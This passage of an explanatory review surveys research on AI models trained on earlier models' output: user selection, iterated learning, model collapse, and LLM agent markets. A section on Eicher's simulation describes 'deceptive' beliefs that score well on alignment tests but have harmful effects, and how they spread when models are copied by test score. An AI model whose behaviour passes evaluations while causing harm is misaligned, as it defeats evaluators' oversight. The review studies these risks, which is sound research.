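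The experiments used the same ten classes of pictures, again with a classifier in place of users. With no reference data, users who initially preferred planes raised the share of plane pictures from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats did the same for cats. When 90 percent of each round's data was real photographs, the classes stayed close to equal whichever class users initially preferred. With half real photographs, the share of planes levelled off at around 50 percent.

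Wei and colleagues repeated the test on text, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and four kinds of news story. When the simulated users preferred sports and there was no reference data, sports stories made up more than 90 percent of the model's output after ten rounds. But the model reproduced the mix in its training data poorly, and didn't produce the four kinds equally even when it trained only on an equal mixture of them.

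Real training was also slower than the equations imply. With the experiments' settings, the share of planes should rise from 10 to about 94 percent in one round, but in a second type of image model it was only 58 to 59 percent after ten rounds in each of three runs. Wei and colleagues attribute such differences to imperfect training and to pictures that became blurrier each round.

These experiments provide little evidence about changing preferences, because the simulated users' tastes hardly changed. They moved 1 percent of the way towards the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds the original tastes still had a weight of 82 percent. When the researchers raised this rate to 30 percent, planes took over more slowly. The users' tastes first drifted towards the model's varied output, which weakened their selection for planes, and then moved back towards planes as planes became common.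 No experiment paired a model that had a strong initial bias with users who preferred something else.

Developers can use reference data to protect particular kinds of output. Wei and colleagues looked for the cheapest reference mixture that would keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each above 8 percent of a model's output, assuming that real pictures of these classes cost far more to collect than pictures of planes. The mixture they chose, made almost entirely of those four classes, kept each above 8 percent even though two-thirds of the training data came from the model. An equal mixture of all ten classes failed to do so even when it made up half of the training data. When they used the same method on news text with a target of 15 percent world news, the result was 14 percent.

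### Learners' own biases

Copying can change what passes from one model to the next even if nobody selects anything. Researchers on language evolution study this with iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses learners who follow Bayes's rule. Each learner starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible language $h$ before hearing any data $d$. After hearing some data, the learner updates these probabilities, picks a language at random according to them, and speaks it to the next learner.

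Such a chain ends up reflecting the prior, whatever language it began with. If the speakers' languages already follow the prior $P(h)$, a learner hears data $d$ with the probability $P(d)$ that the prior implies. The next generation's languages then follow

$$\sum_d P(d)\,P(h \mid d) = P(h)$$

so nothing changes further.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that learners give rule A a prior probability of 70 percent and rule B 30 percent. Each learner hears one example, which fits the speaker's rule 80 percent of the time. If the first speaker uses B, the chance that a learner uses A is 48 percent after one generation, 63 percent after two and 68 percent after three. This chance levels off at the prior of 70 percent, so the first speaker's rule has almost no influence after a few generations.

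*Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* explains that learners who always adopt the most probable language can amplify a bias instead of just reflecting it. Suppose learners start with a 70 percent preference for language A over language B, and examples fit the speaker's rule only 60 percent of the time. A learner who hears one example of B will still find A more probable, so every learner adopts A.

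Chains of people show a similar build-up. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes experiments in which adults learned a small artificial language from the previous participant's output. Unpredictable variation gradually disappeared, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

Slight learning biases can also grow over generations of small neural networks. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with ten networks in each of 300 generations. The networks learned words for quantities, and they learned words like "at least three", which stay true as the number grows, slightly more easily than words like "an even number of". The words started with random meanings, but over the generations most came to be of the easier kind. A habit shared by many successive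 models may therefore come from a bias that was weak in each of them.

The learner's own bias, one term in the earlier sum of log-odds, can act again on each model in a chain. A constant bias that multiplied a disposition's odds by 1.05 per generation would multiply them by 4.3 over 30 generations. In Griffiths and Kalish's chain, the bias's effect isn't constant, because the odds stop drifting when they reach the prior.

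### Model collapse

Machine learning researchers call a harmful form of this drift "model collapse", in which models trained on their own output gradually lose rare content and variety. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested whether iterated learning could predict which parts of language disappear and in what order.

The researchers started with 50,000 passages of human text and two language models of about 7 billion parameters, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. In each of ten generations, the current model generated 50,000 new passages, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original base model on them. Each generation therefore began with the same pretrained biases, and changes passed from one generation to the next only through the text. They ran each condition five times.

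Rare forms disappeared first. By the tenth generation, LLaMA-2's text had kept 88 percent of the variety among the most common quarter of sentence constructions but only 32 percent among the rarest. Irregular English verb forms fell by 43 percent. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the far more common "went" mostly survived. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared sooner than basic sentence patterns.

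Guo and colleagues regard a different measure as the best test of their theory. It scores how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar forms. In LLaMA-2's text the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Ordinary accounts of model collapse predict only decline. Iterated learning predicts an early rise, because regular patterns are easier to learn, followed by a loss of useful distinctions if nothing rewards communication.

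The early rise might have come from cleaning up messy human text, so a repeat of the test used artificial text that was regular from the start. The score rose again, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The fall is much clearer than the rise, which gives the theory modest support.

The filtering results matter more for training. In one version, a larger model scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary preserved its meaning, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring 70 percent. The score for system ended at 0.48, compared with 0.31 without filtering. Keeping a random 70 percent made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. In terms of the Price equation, selection worked against a bias in transmission.

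The filter preserved only some of what the models were losing. Irregular verb forms still fell by 15 percent, probably because "wringed" is as easy to understand as "wrung". A disposition that a filter doesn't measure may fade in the same way, although Guo and colleagues measured language, not behaviour such as honesty or caution. They also gave the models no new human text after the start, which is harsher than ordinary training.

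### Copying models that pass a test

Developers also choose which whole models to build on. They may start a new model from one that did well on safety tests, reuse its data or copy its design. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated this process with abstract models, each a set of beliefs. Every belief has a score on an alignment test and a value for its real effect on the world. A deceptive belief has a positive test score but a negative effect. Models with better test scores are more likely to be copied into the next generation.

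The simplest version draws both numbers from bell curves with correlation $\rho$. The expected starting share of deceptive beliefs is

$$\frac14 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

which is 25 percent if the test is unrelated to real effects and about 10 percent if $\rho = 0.8$. With $\rho = 0$, repeated selection raised the share to 35 percent. This is what one would expect, because the test favours all beliefs that score well, and half of those are deceptive when scores are unrelated to effects. With a perfect correlation there were none.

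In a later version, the beliefs came from a benign, a neutral and a deceptive group. The benign and deceptive groups had the same average test score, so selecting by test score could remove neutral beliefs but could not systematically separate the other two. When the deceptive group supplied 10 percent of the initial beliefs, about 32 percent of beliefs were deceptive at the end.

That comparison exaggerates the spread. The 32 percent includes every belief with a good score and a harmful effect, including some from the neutral group. By the same measure, the starting share was probably above 10 percent.

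Eicher then tried several remedies. Updating the test to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and made the models' average effect on the world slightly worse. Steadily improving the test's correlation with real effects cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but lowered test scores. Combining both with random changes to the copied beliefs cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and left test scores about the same.

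Eicher didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear which of them are necessary. The simulation also assumes that evaluators get better at detecting harm, which is the hard part in practice. It trains no language models and mainly shows what follows from its assumptions.

### A market for language-model agents

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran a comparable process with a real language model. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic questions with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The same language model produced the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model was given the rules of the market.

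Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time to break even. In the other, mistakes were free but each token of output cost 1 unit, so an agent lost money on any answer longer than 100 tokens. A third condition, the control, had no money. Each round, two randomly chosen agents left and rewritten copies of randomly chosen prompts replaced them, which kept inheritance and variation but removed selection.

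| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for mistakes | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The figures are averages over ten runs. Charging for tokens greatly reduced accuracy, although no rule penalised correct answers. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right, and accuracy correlated with length at 0.82 across all agents, so selection for short answers also favoured wrong ones. By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and in eight of the ten runs every surviving prompt descended from a single founder.

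In the control, which had no selection, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent, which suggests that the model tends to add advice about careful working when it rewrites a prompt. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but it is large enough to matter. If the rise is real, the fine for mistakes explains only part of the increase to 94 percent in the market with fines. It may still explain more than the remaining 27 points, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average, compared with two in the control, so its prompts went through fewer rewrites. The charge per token is the clearer case of selection, because it had to overcome the model's tendency to add advice.

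An earlier experiment lacked such a control. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which giving away resources benefits the group. In each of ten generations, the more successful half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Groups using Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while groups using GPT-4o did not. The underlying model clearly affected the result, but without a control, the difference could have come from selection or from the way each model rewrites what it reads.

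In both experiments the agents inherited only text, and nobody changed the underlying model's weights. Pilgrim and colleagues also chose a simple task on which length and accuracy were already known to go together. Their result is good evidence that selection can change a trait nobody rewards, but it doesn't show how quickly this happens among commercial models, whose customers can often notice wrong answers and leave.

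### What is known about deployed systems

Several parts of this loop already exist outside the laboratory. JourneyDB is one example, and Ferbach and colleagues cite evidence that LAION-5B, a large web collection used to train image models, already contains generated pictures. The teams behind Qwen and Olmo reused output more directly by training their language models on text that earlier models had written. This can pass dispositions from one company's model to another's without any user choosing them.

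There is also some evidence that models change people. Wei and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who wrote with a biased AI assistant later shifted their opinions on the topic, and another study in which AI assistance altered the tone and meaning of people's writing. These studies measure effects on individuals and don't show that the same people later rewarded a new model for the opinions an old one had given them.

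Most training data also differs from the purely synthetic chains that produce a single winner, because developers keep older human text, add new text and filter both, which gives them some reference data. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the dangers of model collapse for communities with little text online, real outcomes may plausibly be milder than small experiments and theory suggest. The heaviest losses would probably still fall on those communities, whose languages are already rare in the data.

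Nobody appears to have traced a disposition from one deployed model through its users into the training of the next. This would require knowing how much of the new training text came from models, which outputs people chose to keep, and how their preferences had changed. Developers could measure part of this by training one small model on web text from before a widely used model's release and another on text from after it, matched for topic, and comparing their dispositions before any fine-tuning. A difference would not prove that the released model caused it, because the people who write on the web also change for other reasons.
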